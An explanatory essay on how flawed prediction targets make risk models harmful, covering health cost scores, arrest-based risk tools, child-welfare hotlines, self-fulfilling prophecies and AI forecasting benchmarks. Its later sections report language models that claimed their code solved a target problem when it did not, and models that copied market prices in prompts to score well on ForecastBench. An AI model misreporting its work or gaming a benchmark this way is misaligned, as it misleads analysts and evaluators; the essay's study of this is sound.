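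How much this matters depends on how often doctors miss strokes. If two groups have strokes equally often, and doctors miss 2% in one and 4% in the other, the recorded rates are almost the same. If they miss 20% and 40%, the recorded rate in the second group is a quarter lower. A twofold difference in miss rates therefore doesn't by itself imply a large error in the model's probabilities, and differences in who seeks care could matter more.

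### Arrests and offending

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to detain the person before trial, and may consult an estimate of the risk they pose to the public. The judge needs to know about future crime, but the models behind these estimates are trained on future arrests or convictions. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, cites two studies of how enforcement records can differ from actual offending. One found that concentrated policing in Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. The other used mobile-phone data to measure speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

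Adding a person's neighbourhood to a model to account for local policing can make the model worse at predicting crime, even as it gets better at predicting arrests.

The paper demonstrates this with a simple artificial world. Everybody has a level of offending and a number of arrests in each of two periods, and lives in a neighbourhood with more or less policing. Every quantity is scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Policing and offending each raise arrests with a strength of 0.4. Offending in the first period has a correlation of 0.4 with offending in the second. In the version described here, the neighbourhood has no effect on offending.

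Suppose two people's past arrests are both one standard deviation above average, but one lives in a neighbourhood where policing is one standard deviation above average and the other lives where it is one below. Heavy policing explains part of the first person's record, so they have probably offended less than the second, who built up the same record with fewer police around. Since offending tends to persist, the first person is also likely to offend less in future. But the heavy policing will continue too, so the first person is likely to be arrested more often.

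Formulas in the preprint of *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* make it possible to calculate these expectations:

| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from past arrests alone | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Forecast from past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| True expected arrests | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| True expected offending | 0.11 | 0.27 |

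The model with more information predicts arrests exactly right for these two people but ranks them in the wrong order for offending. The simpler model gives them the same prediction, which is closer to the truth about offending for both.

The same pattern holds across the whole population. Error here means root mean squared error, the typical size of a mistake, with large mistakes counting for more.

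| Forecast | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending | Correlation with offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 | none |
| Trained on arrests, using past arrests | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.16 |
| Trained on arrests, using past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.914 | 1.068 | 0.03 |
| Trained on offending, using past arrests and neighbourhood | 1.003 | 0.985 | 0.17 |

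The last row shows that the neighbourhood is useful information. A model trained on arrests uses it to raise its estimates for people from heavily policed areas, whereas a model trained on offending would use it to lower them.

An added variable can do harm even if it doesn't meet the previous section's condition of moving in opposite directions with the label and the outcome. In a linear model like this one, adding the neighbourhood increases the error in predicting offending whenever, among people with equal arrest records, its covariance with future offending is less than half its covariance with future arrests. In this artificial world, that remains true until the neighbourhood's own effect on offending reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as its direct effect on arrests. So even if people in heavily policed areas offend more, it can be better to leave the neighbourhood out.

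The researchers also used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model ranked people better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the larger model ranked people better when they assumed that such people were more likely to reoffend by a large enough margin. The arrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

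Health data allow a more direct test, because they contain a measure of illness as well as cost. The researchers trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which approximates the patterns in the original. The larger model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, while the smaller one had 128, all describing current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but it also reflects past differences in access to care. Removing it made the model more useful, even though the model was still trained on the same flawed label.

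### Comparing the models with what they replaced

These studies mostly compare one model with another. They provide good evidence that predicting cost was worse than predicting health, and that adding more inputs can increase the harm from a flawed label. They don't establish whether any of the models was worse than using no model at all.

A lottery is the simplest alternative for a programme with a fixed number of places. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways of filling the same number of places. The expected results of a lottery can be calculated from the make-up of the sample.

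| Who gets a place | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Winners of a lottery | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Patients with the most predicted chronic conditions | 7.6% | 29.2% |
| Patients the hospital actually enrolled | 3.3% | 19.2% |

Patients chosen by predicted cost have more than three times as much illness as patients chosen by lottery, and Black patients also get a larger share of the places. On these measures, predicted cost, the best-known example of a flawed target, was much worse than a better target but still much better than choosing at random.

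A fairer comparison might be with doctors who choose patients on their own, but the study doesn't include one. The hospital's enrolled patients don't reflect unaided judgement, because their doctors had seen information based on the scores and administrative rules also affected who could join. Obermeyer and colleagues write that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, but even that is uncertain. The enrolled group was 19.2% Black, while choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and chance could easily explain the difference.

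The damage also depends on how much a place in the programme helps patients. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* reports that an evaluation of one of the most prominent programmes for high-cost patients found no reduction in readmissions or costs. Earlier studies may have found better results because patients tend to cost less after an unusually expensive year, even without the programme. If a place brings little benefit, giving it to the wrong person does little harm, though improving the score also helps less.

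Defenders of imperfect scores can reply that unaided judgement is also biased and inconsistent. Doctors in Florida were already missing more strokes in Black patients. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) reviews research showing that doctors often treat similar patients differently. A model trained on many doctors' diagnoses can average out some of these inconsistencies, though not shared biases, so it might outperform a typical doctor even if its label is flawed.

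Research on heart attacks gives this reply some support. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared doctors' testing decisions with a model's risk estimates and found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high. Baicker and Obermeyer (2022) point out that financial incentives can explain why doctors provide too much care, but not why they so often fail to provide valuable care that pays well. If doctors make both kinds of mistake, a model could improve considerably on their decisions.

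But doctors also have information that the model lacks. The heart-attack model overstated the risk of patients whom doctors had left untested, as one would expect if doctors were noticing reassuring signs that the records omit. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of an electrocardiogram, which a doctor can read on the spot but a model based on past records may never receive. The school's grader, who read the essays, had a similar advantage. Unaided judgement can therefore be more accurate than the score even when it is inconsistent and biased. To find out which is better, researchers would have to compare both with a good measure of the disease itself, such as strokes discovered later.

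This comparison is harder for arrests, because nobody has a good measure of offending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* notes that risk assessment tools can be better than people at determining risk. But if researchers evaluate both by re-arrests, they favour a model trained to predict re-arrests over a judge who is trying to anticipate crime. The judge may not predict crime any better, since judges also see arrest records and can mistake heavy policing for heavy offending just as easily.

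In one case in the artificial world, the flawed prediction is worse than none. The model that uses the neighbourhood predicts offending with an error of 1.068, whereas assuming that everyone is average gives an error of 1.000. This is partly because the model's forecasts vary far more than they should, and someone who knew this could shrink them. The model's ranking still contains a little information about offending.

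Whether a score so weakly related to future offending is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a court detains the 10% of people with the highest scores. Their average future offending would be 0.28 standard deviations above the mean under the model that uses only past arrests, but only 0.05 under the model that also uses the neighbourhood. If detention does more good than harm only for a group whose average is at least 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, the first model is better than releasing everyone and the second is worse, even though the second predicts arrests more accurately.

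## What if the recorded outcome depends on past decisions?

The records in the previous section were flawed because they measured something else, such as spending instead of illness. An accurate record can also be a flawed target if past decisions affected the outcome. Suppose a hospital gave a patient extra care and the patient stayed well. The record of good health is correct, but it doesn't show how ill the patient would have become without the care. A doctor needs to know that when deciding whether to give a similar patient the same care.

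*Decision dependency* means that an earlier decision changed the recorded outcome. Researchers usually write Y for the recorded outcome, Y(0) for what would have happened without the intervention, and Y(1) for what would have happened with it. In this section, Y is the label and Y(0) is the outcome of interest. A model trained on past records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past decisions, where X is what is known about a case. But someone deciding whom to help needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without help.

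Let π(X) be the share of past cases with information X that received the intervention, and let b(X) be the amount by which the intervention lowers their risk. If nothing outside X affected both who received it and how they would have fared, then

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − π(X) × b(X).

The records therefore understate risk most for the people who were most likely to get help and who benefited most from it.

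### When help makes people look low-risk

Suppose a child-welfare hotline receives 1,000 calls about each of two types of family, and its workers can investigate half of all calls. An investigation can lead to services that make another call less likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another call without an investigation | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of another call after an investigation | 10% | 4% |
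| Share of calls investigated in the past | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded rate of another call | 14% | 18.4% |

A model trained on these records gives type A families a 14% risk and type B families an 18.4% risk. It is perfectly calibrated for the records but ranks the families in the wrong order. If the hotline investigates the calls with the highest scores, it will investigate every type B family and no type A family. As a result, 540 families will be the subject of another call. The workers' earlier choices led to 324 such families, a lottery would lead to 420, and investigating only type A families would lead to 300. The model is therefore worse than a model of E[Y(0) | X], the workers or a lottery.

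*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in more than 30,000 real calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers trained two models to predict whether the hotline would receive another referral within six months. The standard model was trained on every call, and the alternative only on calls that workers had decided not to investigate. When compared with the recorded outcomes, the standard model looked well calibrated and the alternative seemed to overestimate risk. The researchers then estimated what would have happened without any investigations. When compared with those estimates, the alternative was well calibrated and the standard model underestimated risk.

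The estimate assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the families' risk, and nobody can test that assumption. The researchers therefore also checked the models against another sign of danger, whether social workers later placed the child outside the home. The standard model had an AUROC of 0.48 at predicting placement, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.62 for the alternative. If the county had used the standard model to choose half of all calls for investigation, it would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, about as many as it would have missed by choosing at random. With the alternative, it would have missed 27%.

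This is good evidence that the standard model was worse than a model of a better target. It can't show whether the model was worse than the social workers, because they place children only after an investigation and so had investigated every one of these cases.

Sometimes a past decision prevents any outcome from being recorded. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can preserve an old mistake. Suppose a bank has always rejected a group whose members would have repaid often enough to be profitable. A new rule that also rejects the group can look as profitable as any other on the bank's records, because those records contain no loans to the group. If the bank adopts that rule, it earns less than it could, though not necessarily less than it would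 without a model.

### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

The hotline would probably notice its mistake, because it would soon get the most calls about the families its model rated safest. In other cases, a harmful model can look better after people start using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen, and describe when, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

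Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been giving it to everyone, but wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those most likely to survive six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who benefit.

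The example has no numbers, so suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| Number alive after six months | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Centre treats nobody | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Centre follows the model | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The model gives patients with slow-growing tumours a 0.6 chance of survival and the others 0.4, which exactly matches the survival rates in the centre's records. After the centre adopts the model, 20 more patients die. The centre still treats 100 people, but saves no more lives than if it treated nobody. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.22.

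Discrimination improves because the gap in survival between the two groups widens. The model ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as less likely to survive, and withholding their treatment lowered their survival further. The Brier score improves because survival among these patients is now further from 50%, which makes it easier to predict, and this outweighs the error from the forecast now being too high.

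In the formal setup, X has two values, such as slow and fast growth, and Y = 1 is a good outcome, such as survival. The earlier policy, π₀, either treated everyone or treated no one. The new policy, π_f, treats patients whose forecast f(x) is above a threshold t:

π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > t, and 0 otherwise.

Let p₀ and p_f be the probabilities of the outcome under the old and new policies. The model is *harmful* to group x if

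p_f(Y = 1 | x) < p₀(Y = 1 | x),

and *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one. A harmful self-fulfilling prophecy meets both conditions.

The main theorem is that such models exist, and that they are more than a trivial exception, under three assumptions. The old policy treated everybody alike, the new one treats the two groups differently, and the mix of patients stays the same. Two further results show where to find them:

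- If treatment never lowers the chance of a good outcome, so that P(Y(1) = 1 | x) ≥ P(Y(0) = 1 | x) in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling. This also requires that each group has some good and some bad outcomes under both policies.
- If everyone used to get the treatment, the model harms group x exactly when π_f(x) = 0 and P(Y(1) = 1 | x) > P(Y(0) = 1 | x). In words, the new policy withholds treatment from a group that benefits from it.

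Neither result depends on how accurate the model was before the centre adopted it. Testing the model more thoroughly on old records or another hospital's records would not reveal the danger.

This formally proves that a prediction can be worse than none, where having no prediction means keeping the earlier policy. In the radiotherapy example, treating everyone may be the wrong comparison if the centre wanted to treat fewer people anyway, but the model also does worse than a lottery. If the centre had chosen 100 of the 200 patients at random, about 90 would have survived. Treating only the patients with fast-growing tumours would have kept all 100 survivors with half as many treatments.

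Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found harmful self-fulfilling prophecies without assuming extreme effects. Some of these prophecies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. But real doctors rarely treat everyone alike and don't always follow a threshold, and models usually have many inputs. The proof doesn't cover those situations. Still, doctors do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis, and some prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer exist partly to prevent futile treatment. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites medical evidence that self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions have affected survival.

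### Calibration before and after

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have shown that something had changed. The model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived under the new policy. But medical researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

One might conclude that a good model should be calibrated both before and after people start using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, such a model has had no effect on the outcome it predicts. The change in a group's outcome is

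p_f(Y = 1 | x) − p₀(Y = 1 | x) = [π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)].

The first bracket is the change in treatment and the second is the effect of treatment. If f(x) matched the group's outcome before and still matches it afterwards, the left-hand side is zero, so at least one bracket must be zero. Either the group's treatment didn't change, or it changed but made no difference to the outcome.

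The paper calls such a model useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly overstated. If the centre had used the model's forecasts to treat only the patients most likely to die, it would have stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, on which radiotherapy has no effect. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, so the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided side effects. Unchanged calibration shows that using the model didn't change survival, but it may have changed other things that matter to patients.

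### Warnings that look wrong because people heeded them

A useful prediction can also look like a failure. Coston and colleagues imagine teachers who use a model to decide which pupils need a tutor before an exam. The model perfectly predicts who would fail without one, and everyone with a tutor passes. The sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 30 of each would fail without help. The model flags those 60 pupils, and the 30 boys pass while the 30 girls fail. In the school's records, 30 of the warnings about boys look like false alarms, and none of those about girls do. A reviewer might call the model inaccurate and biased against boys, even though its warnings were correct and only boys benefited from them.

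The same thing happened with the Allegheny County data. The model predicted each family's risk if no one investigated, and it looked badly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes. When the researchers estimated what would have happened without an investigation, the model was well calibrated for both Black and White families. Workers had investigated Black families more often, so the help that followed had lowered the recorded risk for a larger share of them.

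Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the medical version "beneficial self-defeating", meaning that patients do better while the model's discrimination gets worse. A hospital that monitors only discrimination might then withdraw a model that is saving lives. In their two-group setup, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom the hospital treats and what it did before:

| Patients the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises, the model was | If the AUROC falls, the model was |
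|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row. If the hospital used to treat no one and now treats high-risk patients, a treatment that works will bring their outcomes closer to everybody else's. The model will then separate the groups less well, so a falling AUROC is a sign that the treatment is helping. Outside this simple setup, AUROC can also fall because the model doesn't work well on new patients.

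### Predictions that change what they predict

When a model's accuracy falls, developers often retrain it on newer data. Suppose the hotline does this every year, using only the previous year's records. In the first year, it follows the original model and investigates only type B families, so the recorded rates are 50% for type A and 4% for type B. The retrained model ranks type A as riskier, so the hotline investigates only type A families. Their recorded rate falls to 10%, while the rate for type B rises to 20%, and the next model ranks type B as riskier again. The ranking keeps reversing every year, and the number of families who are the subject of another call alternates between 540 and 300.

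*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a general account of such feedback. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. The paper shows that a repeatedly retrained model stabilizes under certain conditions, including that the data change only gradually as the model changes. Without these conditions, the model may never stabilize. The hotline does not meet the condition of gradual change, because a small change in a family's score can decide whether the family is investigated.

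In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon proved, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, that forecasts could influence events and still be calibrated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even when outcomes respond abruptly to the forecast, as long as it can randomize.

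But the calibrated forecasts may not be good ones. A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would predict better on the data that results from using the model. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would predict better even when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

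Perdomo gives an extreme example in which an event happens with probability p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the two errors cancel. The forecaster's Brier score is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can get in this example. A forecast of 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time and a forecast of 1 makes it happen 99% of the time, but both have a Brier score of 0.01, the best possible in this example. If the event is a death, even the best possible accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

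All of these comparisons are between models. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, note that the original framework doesn't cover the case where nobody deploys a model. It therefore can't show whether deploying one does more harm than good. The radiotherapy theorem, by contrast, compares a model with the policy it replaced.

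### Do language models notice the problem?

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, and may let the models choose the target. Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* The models wrote code to predict which children would be reported to a hotline again, how much patients' care would cost, and how much jobseekers would earn. In each setting, an intervention had affected some of the recorded outcomes, and the intended target was the outcome without it. The researchers collected 9,240 responses to seven versions of the request, with varying amounts of guidance. One of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored all the responses, including its own, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its scores.

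The table gives the share of responses that aimed at the right quantity, meaning that their code used a suitable method, such as training only on people who had not received the intervention. Six of the models were tested in August 2026, and the five newer ones in September.

| Models and guidance | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
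| Newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Earlier models, plain description of the setting | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, plain description of the setting | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Earlier models, full guidance | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Newer models, full guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plain description explained how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but left the target implicit. Full guidance gave the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the method. The plain description was enough for the newer models, which suggests that they could handle the problem but often didn't unless prompted. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the data come from a famous job-training study that researchers often use to teach and test methods for this problem.

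Without a hint, the newer models often described the problem in their explanations but ignored it in their code. This happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Of these responses, 63 of the 86 in child welfare and all 21 in employment warned that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention, but only 25 of the 60 in healthcare did. The request without a hint never stated the intended target, so predicting the recorded outcome with a clear warning was arguably reasonable. An analyst could still easily misuse such a response by running the code without reading the explanation, or by accepting the model's choice of target, as analysts often do.

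A more serious failure is claiming that the code solves the problem when it doesn't. When the earlier models had a description of the setting, 8% of their responses made misleading claims, nearly all of this kind. For the newer models, the figure was below 0.2%.

The researchers did not run the code or test its effect on anyone's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that the resulting predictions would be worse than none. When the request told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, almost all of them did. But even suitable code can give wrong answers if its assumptions are false, and only 2% of the suitable responses from earlier models and 21% of those from newer ones named any assumption behind the method. An analyst might therefore not learn that the method can fail if, for example, hotline workers investigated some families because of something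 they heard on the phone and didn't write down.

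## What do AI forecasting scores measure when human opinion is the yardstick?

AI forecasting systems often answer questions that nobody can settle for months or years. In the meantime, their developers can compare the forecasts with a crowd estimate, either a prediction market price or the pooled forecast of a group of people. A crowd estimate is only an opinion about the event, whereas spending and arrest records at least describe something that happened. A forecast may be close to the crowd estimate because both are right, because both are wrong in the same way, or because the system copied the estimate.

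### Three ways to score a forecast

Suppose a market puts the chance of an event at 70%, but the true chance is 60%. Let f be a system's forecast, m the market price and o the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. There are three ways to score the forecast:

- against the event: (f − o)², the ordinary Brier score;
- relative to the price: (f − o)² − (m − o)², the system's Brier score minus the market's;
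- against the price: (f − m)².

The table gives the expected score of three forecasts. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Against the event | Relative to the price | Against the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the true chance | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.7, a copy of the price | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | +0.03 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the market's Brier score from a system's Brier score still judges the system on whether the event happens. The market's score is the same whatever the system forecasts, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast is best. It only means that a system that copies the market price scores zero. If the system is instead scored on how closely it matches the price, human opinion becomes the target. Copying the price then earns a perfect score, and a forecast that corrects the market's error scores no better than one that doubles it.

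Scoring forecasts against the price is appealing because events are a very noisy yardstick. In this example, forecasting 0.6 beats copying the price by 0.01 on average, but it does 0.07 worse when the event happens and 0.13 better when it doesn't. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 380 independent questions of this kind. Many disputes about who forecasts best are based on far fewer questions.

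### How ForecastBench uses market prices

All three kinds of scoring appear in the history of ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which every question is about the future so that models can't have seen the answers in training.

Half of the questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which software generates from regularly updated data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The rest are *market questions* from four platforms where people trade or pool forecasts: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For many of the models,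 the prompt includes the crowd price, usually as it stood ten days before forecasts are due.

At launch, before a market question was settled, ForecastBench scored a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd price. Once the market platform settled the question, ForecastBench replaced that score with one based on the actual result. Karger and colleagues defend the temporary score by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as the end date approaches.

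Scoring forecasts against later market prices is reasonable if those prices are right on average. A forecaster who wants to be close to a future price should report the price they expect, which then equals the probability of the event. Someone who spots a mistake in today's price will see their score improve as the market corrects it. But if the market never corrects it, then until the question resolves they will score worse than someone who copies the market price.

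In ForecastBench's first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best of the 17 models tested. Its Brier score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when an otherwise similar prompt included the crowd price, while its score on dataset questions was 0.138 both times. Part of the gain came from the test's design, because ForecastBench scored models on unresolved market questions against a later value of the same price. If a model didn't answer a market question, ForecastBench filled in the crowd price so that nobody could gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the platforms' websites.

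ForecastBench appears to have since dropped the temporary score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, reproduces the published score of its human experts on market questions using only the 57 that have resolved.

The main leaderboard now scores market questions relative to the market price. The Institute made this change because forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, some harder than others. It measures a market question's difficulty by the market's Brier score and subtracts that from each forecaster's Brier score. Dataset questions have no market, so the Institute estimates their difficulty statistically from how all the forecasters did.

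### Models that copied the price

By 2025, a model could score well on market questions without much forecasting. GPT-4.5 scored best on these questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the prices.

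The correlation alone is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and two competent forecasters working independently would agree closely on those. The exact matches and the tiny median distance are harder to explain without copying.

Copying market prices also hid some of the models' progress. Among models that saw the price, the best Brier scores on market questions improved by about 0.015 a year. On a separate leaderboard for models without prices or other help, the rate was 0.036 a year. Older models that copied already had good scores, which left newer ones less room to improve.

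A system that looked up the current price on the day forecasts were due would have done better than this strategy, which copied a price that was ten days old. As Bastani and colleagues note, more capable systems might look up the price without being asked, so withholding it from the prompt may not be enough to make a forecast independent.

### Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

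The human experts on ForecastBench are *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2024, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters easily beat every model. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

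"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The Institute could not rule out equal accuracy, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. But a test with too few questions could also miss a real difference, even a large one. The Institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also notes that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

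Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had made a similar criticism in April, when the humans were still ahead. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stresses that the AI systems and the superforecasters had answered entirely different questions. The company's reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, whereas the 2024 participants worked largely alone. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine-day exercise, the participants could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. They had no chance to keep updating over the following months, but neither did the models, since each entry is a single forecast.

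The company also objects to the questions, citing one about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which counts as a market question although anyone could answer it from climate data. Its most important objection is that the Institute hadn't examined whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices.

Live contests avoid the extrapolation, because humans and machines answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes one run by Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been about 20 points. The 2026 team result is better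 evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, and it makes Good Judgment's observation that the professionals had won every contest by a large margin out of date.

The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The writer Scott Alexander still relied on the July comparison when he surveyed the field on 19 November, after talking to people at the Institute. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

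### What forecasters added to the price

Matching superforecasters is different from improving on the market. In August 2026, Dominus tested whether each of 527 ForecastBench entries had beaten the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes this as losing to the price that forecasters had been shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. The newer price was somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one on the 3,175 resolved questions that had both. Many entries were therefore compared with a price that reflected information their prompts didn't contain.

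Dominus also calculates what somebody would score by handing back the older price unchanged. This requires the *Brier Index*, a scale on which higher is better, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced. For market questions it is

100 × (1 − √(a + C)),

where a is the forecaster's average score relative to the price and C is the market's average Brier score. Copying the price on the due date makes a equal to zero. In August 2026, C was about 0.077, which gives the following scores.

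| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| A copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's leading entry | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's test models forecast much better when the prompt included the market price, but on average their changes to that price made the forecast worse. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than a forecast that copied the price.

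Someone who can look up the market price would get less accurate probabilities by replacing it with a typical entry's forecast, so for them the prediction is worse than none. This is because the models made worse use of the evidence than the market did. The target wasn't flawed, since ForecastBench scored these forecasts against real events. Many of the models are also old or had no tools, so the result doesn't describe the best current systems.

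In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models resolved Polymarket questions without a market price or any way to search. On questions that resolved in the second half of 2025 or later, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. These were somewhat better than the baseline of about 0.216, which comes from giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened. Qwen 7B, a small open model, was significantly worse than the baseline, at 0.234. The baseline has a slight advantage because nobody knows the exact share in advance.

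Two ForecastBench entries seemed to beat the market: Cassi's leading system, by 0.022 Brier points, and the superforecasters, by 0.017. Each result would be significant on its own (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), but neither is significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out in public. This argument works better for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. The Institute singled out Cassi because it topped this same leaderboard, so the test partly reuses the data that led to its selection. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions in a single round.

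The superforecasters had also seen the market prices. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, and another described moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. Their score therefore measures what they could add to the price rather than how well they would have done without it. The same may be true of Cassi's score.

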